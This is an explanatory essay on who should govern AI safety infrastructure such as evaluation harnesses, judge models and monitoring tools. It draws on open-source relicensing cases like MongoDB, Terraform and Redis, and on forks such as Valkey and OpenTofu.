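# Community governance or vendor control of critical AI safety infrastructure

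## Safety tools, model weights and who controls them

AI safety infrastructure is the shared software, data, services and model weights that people rely on to test, monitor or constrain AI systems. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Teams that test AI models usually write only a small part of what they use and download or rent the rest. Some suppliers are vendors, companies that control a tool and earn money from it or from products around it. An AI developer, a company that trains the models being tested, is also a vendor when it owns a safety tool. Other suppliers are government bodies or nonprofits. A project's steward is whoever has the final say over its code, name, releases and licence.

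People disagree about whether vendors should have the final say over tools used to judge AI safety. The alternative is community governance, in which people from several organisations share decisions under published rules, so no company can change the terms alone. Vendors have a serious claim to control because they often pay for the work, and a shared project without money can go unmaintained. How much their control matters depends on which part of a safety test they control.

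### One test and what it depends on

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a new model, and a small outside team has two weeks to test whether the model would help someone break into a company's network. The example is hypothetical, but its parts are ordinary.

The team starts with task data, 300 prompts that it will run ten times each. Half are requests for advice on an attack. The other half are tasks in which the model must break into a practice computer to read a hidden string of characters. The team runs the prompts with an evaluation harness, which is software that tests a model, records what it did and computes scores. The harness sends each prompt to the model under test, which runs on the developer's servers, so the harness needs an access key from the developer. When the model replies with a command, the harness executes it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents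 hostile code from doing harm outside it, and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

Scoring the break-ins is easy because the harness only has to look for the hidden string in the answer. The advice is harder to score, and nobody on the team has time to read 1,500 replies, so the harness passes them to a judge model (an AI model that scores another model's answers) with instructions for telling real help from generalities. The logs record every prompt, command, reply and verdict.

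The developer reads the team's report and releases the model with two protections. A safety classifier, a model that labels text or actions as harmful or harmless, screens incoming requests. A monitoring tool records and checks what the deployed system does so that staff can catch what the classifier missed.

| Part | Possible owner | What stops if the owner withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Task data | A university group, a security company, an AI developer that paid for it | New runs of the same test |
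| Evaluation harness | A government institute, a nonprofit, a vendor | Fixes and support for new models; downloaded copies still run |
| Sandbox | An open-source project, a cloud company | The break-in half of the test, until the team sets up another sandbox |
| Model under test | The AI developer | The whole test |
| Judge model | An AI developer, perhaps a competitor of the one under test | Scoring of the advice, and comparison with earlier scores |
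| Stored logs | The team, or a vendor that hosts them | Any later check of how the score came about |
| Monitoring tool | A vendor | The operator's view of the deployed system, at once |
| Safety classifier | An AI developer, a cloud company | Screening, at once |

Real tests have the same structure. *CyberSecEval 4*, part of the public test collection Inspect Evals, takes its task data from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike and runs on a harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute. On several tasks, its default judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but the maintainers used GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, when they tried the suite on five models in April 2026.

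OpenAI will close both models to ordinary customers on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October. Its stated minimum is six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Anyone who runs the same questions after that date will need another judge, unless they can buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI or find a host that still offers the old model.

Changing the judge model can change the score even when the answers stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) gave fixed sets of answers to eight judge models and compared the verdicts with reference labels. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the smallest Qwen3 model picked the better answer 46% of the time and the next size up 62%. Successive releases of MiniMax models, however, differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the pairwise tests, which is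 within the noise. These were general comparisons of answers, so the shift in a hacking test could be larger or smaller. A team can measure it by running the old and new judges on the same answers, but only if the old judge is still available.

The invented test also omits much of the infrastructure used in evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides this infrastructure into five layers, and the harness belongs to one. The others isolate untrusted code, manage and audit calls to model providers, give researchers their machines and data, and supply the computing power to host very large open-weight models, whose makers have published the weights for download. Each layer has its own suppliers.

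### The handles of control

Control over a project has at least eight parts, which different organisations can hold: copyright and the licence, contributor licence agreements, the trademark, the right to approve changes, package and update channels, hosting, private data, and the maintainers' payroll. "Ownership" is therefore too imprecise a word for what all these suppliers have.

A copyright holder sets the licence, the terms on which other people may use the work. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and pass on the code, even inside a closed product, if they keep the copyright notice. A copyleft licence grants the same freedoms, but anyone who passes on a changed version must release its source code under the same terms. The Affero General Public License extends that duty to people who run a changed version as an online service. Both kinds are open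 source. A source-available licence lets people read the code but restricts some uses, typically selling the software as a competing service, so it is not open source. One example is the Business Source License, which HashiCorp adopted for its infrastructure tool Terraform in 2023.

A contributor licence agreement is a contract that gives a project's owner extra rights over contributors' code, often including the right to relicense it (publish future versions under different terms). Without one, contributors keep the copyright in their code, and a company that wants to abandon a copyleft licence needs permission from all of them. Foster and Germonprez (2026) advise organisations that fear sudden changes to consider projects without such agreements, in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*. This advice is sound for copyleft projects but weaker for permissive ones, because a permissive licence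 already allows any company to put its later versions under stricter terms.

An open licence protects the copies people already have and their right to develop those copies independently. This protection is valuable, but it does not oblige anyone to publish the next version or deliver it in a usable form. Perforce, the company that owns the server-configuration tool Puppet, left the open code under Apache 2.0 but announced that it would publish new code less often. The public version is now several releases behind the one under Perforce's commercial agreement. Broadcom did something similar in August 2025 with Bitnami, a widely used source of ready-to-run software packages. The source code is still open, but new versions and security updates of the packages require a subscription. Foster and Germonprez call such decisions unilateral, and neither company had to change the open licence to make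 them.

Safety testing tools are distributed through the same channels. A team that installs a testing harness with one command gets whatever the package's account holder last published. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), the package listing for its harness Inspect, lists an MIT licence. The licence sets out what people may do with the code, but the account holder still decides what the next update contains.

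A trademark is the right to a name. People who continue Puppet's open code do so under the name OpenVox, and every user has to learn that this is the same tool. In testing, readers also rely on the name to know that two scores came from the same test. If a copy of a test is renamed, its maintainers have to convince readers again that the scores are comparable, even if every line is identical.

Someone also has to accept each change to the official version, and when the tool is a test, that person helps decide what counts as a pass. Until the maintainers fixed the problem on 21 April 2026, three of the scorers in the CyberSecEval 4 code recorded a failure whenever the judge model wrapped its verdict in formatting that the code could not read. An outsider who finds the next such fault may not be able to fix it in the official version, because *inspect-evals 0.30.0* accepts code only from contributors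 the maintainers have approved in advance. Everyone else can report the problem and upload logs that show it. This restriction is a reasonable way to protect quality, and outsiders can still repair their own copies, but other people will keep citing the official one.

Hosting gives a vendor more abrupt control, because it can shut the service down. Humanloop sold companies a hosted service for evaluating and monitoring AI applications. On 13 August 2025 it told customers that its team was joining Anthropic and that the platform would close 26 days later, on 8 September, after which any data they had not exported would be "permanently inaccessible" (Humanloop, 2025). OpenAI allowed much longer when it retired its hosted Evals service. In June 2026 it announced a shutdown scheduled for 30 November (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*) and directed users to another tool, Promptfoo. Teams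 can avoid part of this risk with little effort by keeping their own records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, for example, writes its logs to a folder on the user's machine by default.

A host can also cut off access to material that belongs to somebody else. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, was a standard test of mathematical ability until the education company Art of Problem Solving sent a copyright notice. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now contains only a description and a message that access is disabled. Neither the researchers who assembled the test nor the people who ran it controlled whether it stayed available there. According to Inspect Evals' *MATH*, the maintainers of that version of the test switched to another copy of the data.

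Access to the model under test depends almost entirely on who hosts it. Unless the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can use the model only on the developer's terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside, under protocols covering the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment and the timing of publication. Making the test harness fully open would not give any other organisation the same access.

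Private test questions can't be released under an open licence, because they lose their value once models have trained on them. Someone has to keep them secret, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows the advantages of controlling them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems and owns them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that wrote the test, may run it on any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. OpenAI, whose own models take the test, could also see the solutions, except for 50 problems whose answers Epoch AI planned to withhold. Withholding those answers protects part of the measurement but doesn't change who owns the problems.

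The last means of control is employing the people who maintain the software. Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of cloud software, belongs to a foundation, but all its maintainers worked for one company, Buoyant. In February 2024 Buoyant reserved the stable, ready-to-run releases for its customers, and the foundation's ownership did not prevent it. This was not clearly bad for the project, because by October Buoyant reported that it had doubled its recurring revenue and become profitable, and it spent some of the money on more maintainers. Humanloop's customers fared worse, because the service closed when its team left. Data Phoenix's *Humanloop's team joins Anthropic as competition in the enterprise AI market tightens* reports that Anthropic hired the three founders and about a dozen engineers without acquiring the company's assets.

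### Four kinds of steward

A vendor usually has most of the control over a project because it employs the maintainers, owns the name and runs the servers. It can therefore decide quickly, and it can pay for the work out of sales, but it also has a reason to favour its own products.

A foundation is a nonprofit that holds a project's name and legal assets and sets rules for its governance. The Linux Foundation is the best-known example in software. Other organisations' employees usually do most of the programming, which is how Buoyant kept its influence over Linkerd. An independent nonprofit, as the term is used here, builds and runs the tool with its own staff and answers to its own board, so its main weakness is more likely to be its dependence on grants. A government steward is a public body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, that owns or directs the project, which exposes the project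 to ministers' decisions and public budgets.

Mixed control is common. For example, Meridian Labs, a separate organisation, is credited as co-developer of *Inspect*, the harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### When a part is critical

Shared governance takes time and money, and few would bother with it for a script that a student could rewrite in an afternoon. It makes sense to reserve it for the critical parts of the infrastructure, if those can be identified.

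Open-source organisations have tried to measure how critical a project is. Google's *Finding Critical Open Source Projects* (2020) introduced a criticality score between 0 and 1, but acknowledged that a dependency critical for one user "may be entirely absent for another". The Linux Foundation uses the score to choose which outside projects to track in its *LF Open Source Index*. However, OpenSSF (2022), the security group that publishes the score, pointed out that its count of dependents covers only open-source projects, so it misses companies that use the code privately. This is a large gap for safety tools, because much of the important testing happens inside AI developers and governments. These tools also have few users, and the stakes vary between them. The UK AI Security Institute has helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluators METR and Apollo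 Research to adopt its sandbox tools, but these three users would barely register in a download count.

Financial supervisors use better criteria to decide which technology suppliers are critical. According to the Spanish securities regulator CNMV (2025), supervisors applying the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act consider a supplier's systemic importance, whether it supports important functions and how easily customers could replace its service. They start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, so private firms' dependence on a supplier also counts.

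A workable test for AI safety infrastructure can borrow from this and ask how many depend on the part, how soon they would feel its loss, and how hard it is to replace. The number should give weight to what rests on the part, so that one government's release decisions count for more than a hundred hobby projects. The two questions about time belong together:

gap without the part = time to replace it − (notice given + time until the loss is felt)

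If the result is zero or less, users can move in time. A Humanloop customer who needed two months to move a live monitoring system would have had 26 days' notice and felt the loss at once, leaving a gap of about five weeks. The gap is much smaller for a harness under an open licence, because the copy on the team's own machines may run for months before a new model requires an update. For logs that nobody exported, the replacement time is infinite. A team can replace a judge model within the day if it only needs to score answers, but it can't compare the new scores with last year's results unless it ran both judges side by side beforehand. Replacement time therefore depends on what the team needs the tool to do.

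A part of the safety infrastructure is critical when many important decisions depend on it and users who lost access would be without it for a long time. The same part may or may not be critical depending on how much notice its owner gives and what users have already copied, both of which can be negotiated.

The choice between community governance and vendor control can therefore be made separately for each part of the infrastructure and each kind of control over it. A vendor could keep paying the maintainers of a harness while a foundation holds the name, and an independent nonprofit could keep the secret test questions, which neither the vendor nor the foundation should see.

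## How companies change the terms of open software

Dividing control in this way is wasted effort if owners seldom use their powers. AI safety tools are too new to have much of a record, but databases and cloud software have a longer one. Since 2018, several companies whose software anyone could use, change and sell have released new versions under terms that protect their own sales. Others kept the open licence but stopped giving away the finished product.

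### What makes relicensing possible

A company can relicense a project only if it holds enough rights over the code, and it usually does so only if someone else is making money from it. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, traces a chain of events from worries about profit, through investor pressure, to a new licence and sometimes a hard fork, which is a separate continuation of the project under new leadership.

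A program's copyright owner can offer it to different people on different terms, as companies do when they sell a commercial licence alongside a free one. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, had many outside contributors, but they had given their code under the permissive BSD licence, so the company could relicense later versions without asking them, as Brockmeier (2024) points out in *The race to replace Redis*. MongoDB, another database, was first licensed under the copyleft Affero General Public License (AGPL), so the company needed extra rights over any outside code to relicense it.

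The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is at the other extreme. So many people and companies own pieces of it that nobody could get them all to consent to a new license. Dolan calls relicensing it impracticable in *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* (2023). He is an executive at the Linux Foundation, which has an interest in moving projects away from vendors, but the legal point doesn't depend on that interest.

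The motive usually involves a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon that rents out computing power. Under a permissive licence, a cloud provider can run an open source database on its own servers and charge customers to use it without paying the people who wrote it. Amazon began selling Redis this way in 2013. The company behind the database sells the same kind of hosted service but also has to pay the programmers.

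Investors add pressure. The company Redis has taken more than $350 million in venture funding since 2011. A free licence helps such a company early on, because developers can download the product without asking a manager or a salesperson, and some of them later become customers. Once the product sells well, vendors "feel they need the goodwill of open source less urgently than before", according to Dirk Riehle, a researcher on commercial open source whom Foster quotes.

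A company can change its licence with little more than an announcement and a new licence file. The change applies only to future versions, because everyone who has a copy of an earlier version already has permission to use it under the open licence, as long as they keep to its conditions. Redis (2024) confirmed that its change was "not retroactive" and that users could keep the earlier versions indefinitely under the old terms.

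The old licence still covers the old code, but the owner decides which licence later fixes carry. When MongoDB (2018) changed its terms, it put every later fix under the new licence, including fixes for versions it had already released. HashiCorp, the maker of Terraform, told competitors that they could not use its future bug fixes or security patches. Redis, by contrast, promised to keep publishing critical security patches under the BSD licence until it released version 9.0 of its free edition. People who stay on an old version can therefore manage without the owner until somebody finds a serious flaw, and then they need someone else to fix it.

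### Four changes of licence

| Software | Date of change | Old licence | New licence | Open licence added since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB (database) | 16 October 2018 | AGPL | Server Side Public License (SSPL) | None |
| Elasticsearch (search engine for a company's own data) | 3 February 2021, announced in January | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic License | AGPL, announced 29 August 2024 |
| Terraform (infrastructure tool) | 10 August 2023 | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | Business Source License 1.1 | None, but each release becomes open after four years |
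| Redis (in-memory database) | 20 March 2024 | BSD | Redis Source Available License or SSPL | AGPL, 1 May 2025 |

Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, dates the start of the recent wave of licence changes to MongoDB's move from the AGPL to the SSPL, which MongoDB wrote for the purpose. The AGPL required companies to publish only MongoDB's own code. Under the SSPL, a company that offers MongoDB as a service must publish the source code of everything it uses to run that service, including management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software (MongoDB, *Server Side Public License FAQ*). A cloud provider would have to publish the code for much of its own platform, so in practice it must buy a commercial licence or stop offering the service. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences as open source, has not approved the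 SSPL.

Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* announced the same licence for Elasticsearch and its companion Kibana, starting with version 7.11, and let users choose the company's own Elastic License instead. Elastic complained that cloud providers sold its products "without contributing back" and that its trademarks were misused. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023), by contrast, bars only competing uses, and each release reverts to the earlier Mozilla licence four years after publication. The first restricted releases will revert in 2027, but by then they will be of little use to a competitor.

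All four companies assured ordinary users that nothing would change for them, which was broadly true for a business that runs a database on its own machines. The new terms can cause problems for companies that build products on the software. Redis defines a competing product as one that is sold to others, derives from Redis's code and significantly overlaps with something Redis sells. Redis can therefore extend the restriction by launching a new product. A customer whose own product then competes may keep using the versions released before the launch, but needs a separate agreement for later versions.

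If an evaluation harness had similar terms, a government institute that ran it on its own computers would be unaffected. But a company that sold safety tests built on the harness would lose the right to new versions once the harness's owner started selling tests too.

In August 2018, after restricting some add-on modules, Redis (2018) had promised that its main product, a database under the BSD licence, would "always remain BSD". LWN, a news site for Linux developers, warned at the time that the promise might not be "ironclad", because some contributors had signed an agreement that might let the company relicense their code. Redis repeated the promise in 2021. It also set up a core team to decide major questions about the project's "architecture, design, or philosophy", and two of the five members came from Alibaba and Amazon.

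Redis kept the promise for five years and seven months. By then the company had a new chief executive, Rowan Trollope, who decided on the change after studying the alternatives for a year. The page describing the core team has disappeared from the Redis website. The company had published both the promise and the rules on its own authority, and nobody outside it had the right to stop the change.

### The partial return to open source

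Elastic and Redis have since added the AGPL as a third choice beside their two restrictive licences. Elastic applied it to the parts of its source code that were already free of charge, according to Elastic's *DevRel newsletter September 2024* (2024). Redis applied it from version 8. Both programs are open source again, but under a stricter licence than the permissive ones they started with.

Neither company called the original change a mistake. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, wrote that it had been painful but "it worked", since Amazon was now "fully invested" in its own fork, OpenSearch, and customers confused the two products less. By Banon's account, Elastic had expected a fork all along. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) likewise wrote that the change had "achieved our goal" because Amazon and Google were maintaining their own fork, Valkey,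 but admitted that the change had "hurt our relationship with the Redis community".

These accounts deserve some suspicion because a company that regretted its decision might write much the same thing, but the timing supports them. Both companies reopened their code only after their largest competitors had moved to different code, when an open licence put much less of their business at risk. In 2018 Redis had rejected the AGPL for its modules partly because it "does not prevent cloud providers" from selling the software as a service. The AGPL had not changed by 2025, but the cloud providers had less use for Redis's code.

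The return also left Redis with an advantage it had not had under BSD, when the company and its competitors had the same rights over the shared code. Since March 2024 Redis has accepted outside code only from people who sign a contributor licence agreement. If that agreement grants the usual rights, Redis can sell the combined code in a closed product or drop the AGPL from future versions, while everyone else has to follow the licence.

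### Holding back the finished product

An owner can get a similar result without changing the licence. Puppet, for example, had for years offered a commercial edition that competed with the free one. After its owner, Perforce, slowed the public releases, people who wanted the current version had to accept a commercial agreement, which is free for up to 25 machines and requires a paid contract above that. Some users chose to continue developing the open code themselves and started OpenVox in January 2025.

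Linkerd belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), whose rules made it hard to change the project's licence. In Linkerd's *Towards a Sustainable Service Mesh* (2024), the project's leaders explained that they wanted it to earn money "without relicensing" and "without violating CNCF rules". They kept publishing the source code and frequent test versions, known as edge releases. They left vendors, in practice Buoyant, to provide only the stable packages, which involve the slow work of adding fixes to older versions.

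Buoyant softened the change by keeping its own edition free for companies with fewer than 50 employees. It also gave users 90 days to move before the new terms took effect on 21 May 2024, ITOps Times (2024) reported. Buoyant called the work behind stable releases "incredibly expensive to build and maintain" in its *Clarifications on Linkerd 2.15 stable announcement*. This is believable, because testing and packaging take time from skilled people and few volunteers enjoy them.

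Changes of ownership led to new terms for users of Bitnami's container images. These images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, had become the usual way to install many popular applications on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. VMware bought Bitnami in 2019, and Broadcom bought VMware in 2023. When Broadcom began charging in August 2025, users who declined to pay had to build and update the images themselves or find someone else who did.

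Foster and Germonprez point out that these restrictions fall mainly on users and much less on cloud providers. This makes them the more relevant precedent for AI safety tools. Most people who test models use a harness without reselling it, so a licence aimed at competitors might never affect them, while a decision to stop publishing working packages would affect them at the next update. Richard Fontana, an open source lawyer, concluded more broadly that people who want software to stay free have to look beyond its licence, in a talk reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026).

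A vendor with a source-available licence can go further than any of these companies did and stop offering new versions free of charge altogether, a scenario Riehle considers in *The new coming relicensing scare?*. Under an open source licence, the threat of a competing fork discourages the owner from raising prices too far. A source-available licence removes most of that threat, because the fork could not compete with the owner. Users who refused to pay would be left with an ageing version and poor prospects of building a community around it. Riehle presents this as a prediction, based partly on interviews with vendors.

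In 2026 Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code and gave AI as the reason. The blog post *Begun the fork war has* lists this among the year's disputes, along with an attempt by the office-software company OnlyOffice to use a clause of the AGPL against Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software. The list is one unsympathetic commentator's selection, so it is weak evidence that such disputes are becoming more common.

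### The vendors' case and the money

The vendors' first argument is the cost of development. MongoDB said it had spent about $300 million on research and development over a decade, while cloud companies could "capture all of the value while contributing little back to the community". HashiCorp said it spent tens of millions of dollars a year on open source products. Elastic argued that resale by cloud providers "diverts funds that would have been reinvested into the product". MongoDB also acknowledged that the new license "helps our business".

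The argument is strongest for software that doesn't exist yet. If a richer company can always sell a product more cheaply because it carries none of the development cost, fewer companies will pay to develop software in the open. MongoDB claimed that small companies were already keeping their code closed for this reason. A start-up deciding whether to publish a good monitoring tool for AI systems would face the same problem. Source-available code is better for the tool's users than code they can't read.

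The charge of free-riding fits some cases better than others. The vendors' own employees had written nearly all of Elasticsearch and Terraform. At Redis, however, Brockmeier found that one engineer at Tencent, which runs a large cloud business, had made nearly a quarter of the changes since version 7.0.0. Foster and Germonprez's *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), a study of online discussions around the Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis disputes, concludes that vendors used the accusation to justify changing the rules unilaterally. This conclusion leaves open whether the accusation was true.

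Dolan replies that the vendors free-ride too, since their products run on Linux and rely on thousands of open source packages. The vendors also benefited from the open licence while they were growing, because outsiders contributed code, documentation and guides that they might never have written for a restricted product. openpath.quest's *Relicensing and Rug Pulls* (2024) counters that a project can betray outside developers only if it really has them. Sentry, which records errors in running software, changed its licence in 2019, and no viable fork followed because nobody outside the company had been developing it. This view seems too lenient, since users also invest in a tool when they build their systems around it. But the vendors' argument about free-riding justifies a restrictive licence from the first release much better than it justifies a switch after people depend on the software.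 According to Riehle, some vendors are now considering a restrictive licence from the start, while others plan to stay open and compete on quality, speed and their brand.

Relicensing does not appear to reliably raise money for better software, which might have justified it. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compared the results of four listed companies (MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which sells data-streaming software). Revenue grew at about the same rate after the licence changes as before. MongoDB's market value grew greatly, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable at the time.

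This is weak evidence in both directions. It covers only four companies, and one of them, Confluent, changed its licence before it went public, so it has no published results from before the change. Three of the four were also RedMonk's clients. More seriously, nobody knows how the companies would have done under their old licences. Growth tends to slow as a company gets bigger, so a steady rate could mean that the new licence helped. RedMonk acknowledged most of these limits, and its finding is best read as showing no obvious benefit. Investors may have looked mainly at MongoDB, whose shares rose from about $33 at its flotation to more than $350 by March 2024. Much of its growth came from its own hosted service, which customers might have bought under either licence.

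Buoyant's result is more favourable to vendors. About eight months after the announcement, the company reported that its recurring revenue had doubled, with part of the money paying for more maintainers. Linkerd has continued since then, and Buoyant says version 2.20 came out in June 2026. However, Buoyant published no figures to support the revenue claim and had every reason to present the decision as a success. Doubling is also easier from a small base. Still, holding back packages could plausibly earn more than changing a licence. A vendor that uses a licence aimed at competitors can seek money only from a few large firms, which can afford to develop a substitute. If it charges for stable packages instead, every larger user has to either pay or do extra work.

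### What the number of cases can tell

Foster counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved from open source to other licences between 2018 and late 2024. Dolan's table from a year earlier lists ten. Cal.com would bring Foster's total to at least 19, although Elasticsearch and Redis have since become open source again. Puppet, Linkerd and Bitnami don't count because their licences never changed.

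The total also depends on what counts as a project. HashiCorp (2023) named eight products in one announcement, and Dolan lists them in a single row. The data behind Foster's figure grew out of TODO Group's *List of open source projects that have been relicensed*, a discussion in which people from corporate open source offices added the cases they remembered. Famous projects are easier to remember, so the discussion may have missed small libraries that changed their terms.

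Even a perfect count would not give the risk for any one project, because nobody has established how many projects could have been relicensed. Eighteen cases in seven years would mean an average risk of about 2.6% a year if there were 100 such projects, or about 0.13% if there were 2,000. Either average would also combine projects with very different risks. The Linux kernel's risk is close to zero, while a database with one owner, impatient investors and a cloud provider selling the same product is far above the average. For a safety tool, it is more useful to find out who can relicense the code, who employs the maintainers and who builds the packages that people install.

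## What forks have saved and what they could not

Users who reject an owner's new terms can still fork the last open version. Forking can work in practice, as the still-active hard forks of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis show, but it only helps if someone does the programming.

### Who writes the code after a split

Foster's 2024 study compared the three projects with their forks, OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey, using public records of commits, which are changes to a project's code saved under an author's name. Scripts matched authors to employers by the company in their profile or the domain of their email address. Foster looked up other active contributors by hand, on LinkedIn or by asking people in the projects. This was slow, so the study counted only regular contributors, defined as people with at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five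 for the other projects.

The table shows what happened in the original projects to regular contributors who did not work for the vendor.

| Project | Outside regulars, year before the new licence | Their share of commits | Outside regulars afterwards | Their share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 | 1% | 2 (first year) | 1% |
| Terraform | 2 | 1% | 2 (first year) | 1% |
| Redis | 12 | 54% | 0 (first six months) | 0% |

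Elastic's employees wrote over 95% of the changed lines in Elasticsearch both before and after the company changed its licence. HashiCorp's position in Terraform was similar, so neither company had many outside programmers to lose.

In its last year under an open licence, Redis had 12 regular outside contributors, from companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. They made 54% of the commits, while six Redis employees made 28%. The employees added 80% of the lines, but Foster attributes much of that to a few very large changes. After the licence changed, some of the outsiders made one to three more commits, probably to finish work in progress, and then stopped. None reached the five commits needed to count as a regular, but this slightly overstates the loss because the count covered six months after the change and a full year before it.

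Most of them went to Valkey. In its first six months, the fork had 29 regular contributors at 10 companies, including 18 who had worked on Redis. By the end of the first year, according to Foster's 2026 slides, it had 52 at 13 companies, including 22 who had worked on Redis. People with Redis experience got the fork going, but they made up only four of the 23 contributors added later.

None of OpenTofu's regular contributors in its first year had contributed to Terraform before. There were 31 of them, at 11 organisations, although more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its decision. Spacelift added 55% of the new lines, and Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr together added 80%. All three sell services for managing Terraform setups, in direct competition with HashiCorp.

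OpenSearch began as Amazon's own project, and the evidence that it became more independent before Amazon gave it to a foundation is mixed. Between its first year and the year before the transfer, the share of added lines that came from Amazon's regular contributors fell from 80% to 63%, but their share of commits rose from 34% to 49%. Neither trend is certain, because about half of the first year's commits came from people with fewer than ten commits, whose employers are not in the table. In the later year, one employee of the cloud company Aiven wrote about three-quarters of the lines added by regular contributors from outside Amazon.

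*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026), a newer study, seems to contradict the Redis result. It compared contributors in the year before and the year after relicensing and found no mass exodus of outsiders from the core group. Some core contributors became less active, and some inactive ones returned.

The difference comes mostly from the choice of projects. Lumbard and colleagues did not study Redis. They studied Terraform, MongoDB, Elastic's Kibana and Confluent's Schema Registry, where the vendors' own staff made most of the commits before and after the license change. Both studies found that few outsiders left Terraform, the only project they have in common. They also measure participation differently, so someone who drops from 40 commits to three moves down a level in one study and is no longer counted in the other. The most likely explanation is that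 relicensing drives outsiders away when they do much of the work and have somewhere else to go, but only Redis provides evidence that having somewhere else to go matters.

Lumbard and colleagues also found that activity was mostly flat or slightly lower after relicensing, and suggest that the change may stall a community's growth. Terraform may be an exception. By Foster's count, HashiCorp's regular contributors made 971 commits in the year before the new licence and 1,620 in the year after. This counts in the vendor's favour, but one year of commits can't show that the licence caused the increase.

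*Freeriding and Rebellion*, Foster and Germonprez's study of the same three disputes, addresses why people leave, which commit counts don't explain. It treats the forks as rebellions against the vendors' unilateral changes. "Rebellion" describes Redis's outside maintainers better than it describes Amazon, which is many times the size of Elastic. Because all three disputes ended in a fork, the study can't show why users of other relicensed projects put up with the new terms.

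### Where the forks stand at the end of 2026

Valkey looks the healthiest. Version 9.2 came out on 19 November, according to the Linux Foundation's *Valkey 9.2 Lowers Cost of AI Workloads On Existing Infrastructure*. Valkey's *Leadership* page lists nine technical steering committee members from eight companies. Amazon's cloud division has two seats and provides the chair.

Valkey's main difficulty now is that contributors propose more code than its maintainers have time to review. Pham (2026), in *ValkeyConf 2026*, a conference report on the project's own site, relays figures from the committee member Jacob Murphy. The number of contributors nearly doubled, and they proposed about twice as many changes in 2026, containing about three times as many lines, partly because AI tools now help write them. In response, the project uses AI to catch routine problems and has given more people responsibility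 for reviewing. AI tools make a fork easier to start, but somebody still has to decide which changes belong in it.

Amazon gave OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024. Some Amazon customers had written improvements but could not contribute them, because their employers' policies barred them from giving code to a project without a "vendor-neutral place", as Amazon told Raconteur. A year later OpenSearch reported more than 8,800 contributions since the move, and a rise from 70th to 17th among Linux Foundation projects by contributor activity. Its executive director has since said that more than 400 companies contribute, according to Digital Today. The project also reports over a billion downloads, but one company's servers can download the same package thousands of times. These figures don't show how much of the code Amazon still writes, which matters most for the project's independence.

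OpenTofu moved within the Linux Foundation to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in April 2025. It released version 1.13 in September 2026, with official builds for Windows computers that use ARM chips, according to Linuxiac's *OpenTofu 1.13 IaC Tool Brings Windows ARM64 Support, Smarter Planning* (2026).

OpenTofu has also had legal trouble. In April 2024 HashiCorp accused it of copying code released under the new licence, and OpenTofu replied that the code came from an older, open version. Anhaia claims in *Open Source in 2026* that HashiCorp, now part of IBM, is still pursuing contributors and that some companies have quietly stopped taking part. This is weak evidence, because Anhaia names no court, case or company. But the worry is reasonable, since a legal threat may drive a volunteer or a small firm away well before a judge rules.

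OpenVox continues to offer an alternative to Puppet, and OpenBao began as a fork of HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and keys.

Redict, a fork of Redis, failed. Drew DeVault started it in March 2024 from Redis 7.2.4, the same version Valkey started from, but chose the copyleft LGPL to protect users from another change of terms. In November 2026 he announced that there would be no further versions because Redict "was not able to build a sustainable community" (Linuxiac, *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground*, 2026). By then Valkey had succeeded and Redis had returned to a copyleft licence. DeVault advised users to move to Valkey rather than Redis because of Redis's contributor licence agreement.

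Redict and Valkey make an unusually good comparison because they started from the same code in the same month. Redict's licence protects users better, but it mattered more that Valkey had former Redis contributors whose employers backed the work.

### What stays behind

A fork starts with the code and has to rebuild nearly everything else. *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?* (Robertson, 2026) compares seven forks, from the 2005 split that produced the website software Joomla to Valkey in 2024. All seven kept the code, but none took the name, the trademark or the main web domain.

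| Asset | Who has it after the fork |
|---|---|
| Code up to the last open version | Both sides |
| The owner's later fixes | The owner, unless it publishes them under a licence the fork can use |
| Name, trademark and web domain | The owner |
| Update channel | The owner; the fork builds another, and users have to switch |
| Data on the owner's servers | The owner, until users export it |
| Experienced maintainers | Whichever side they choose, which often depends on who pays them |

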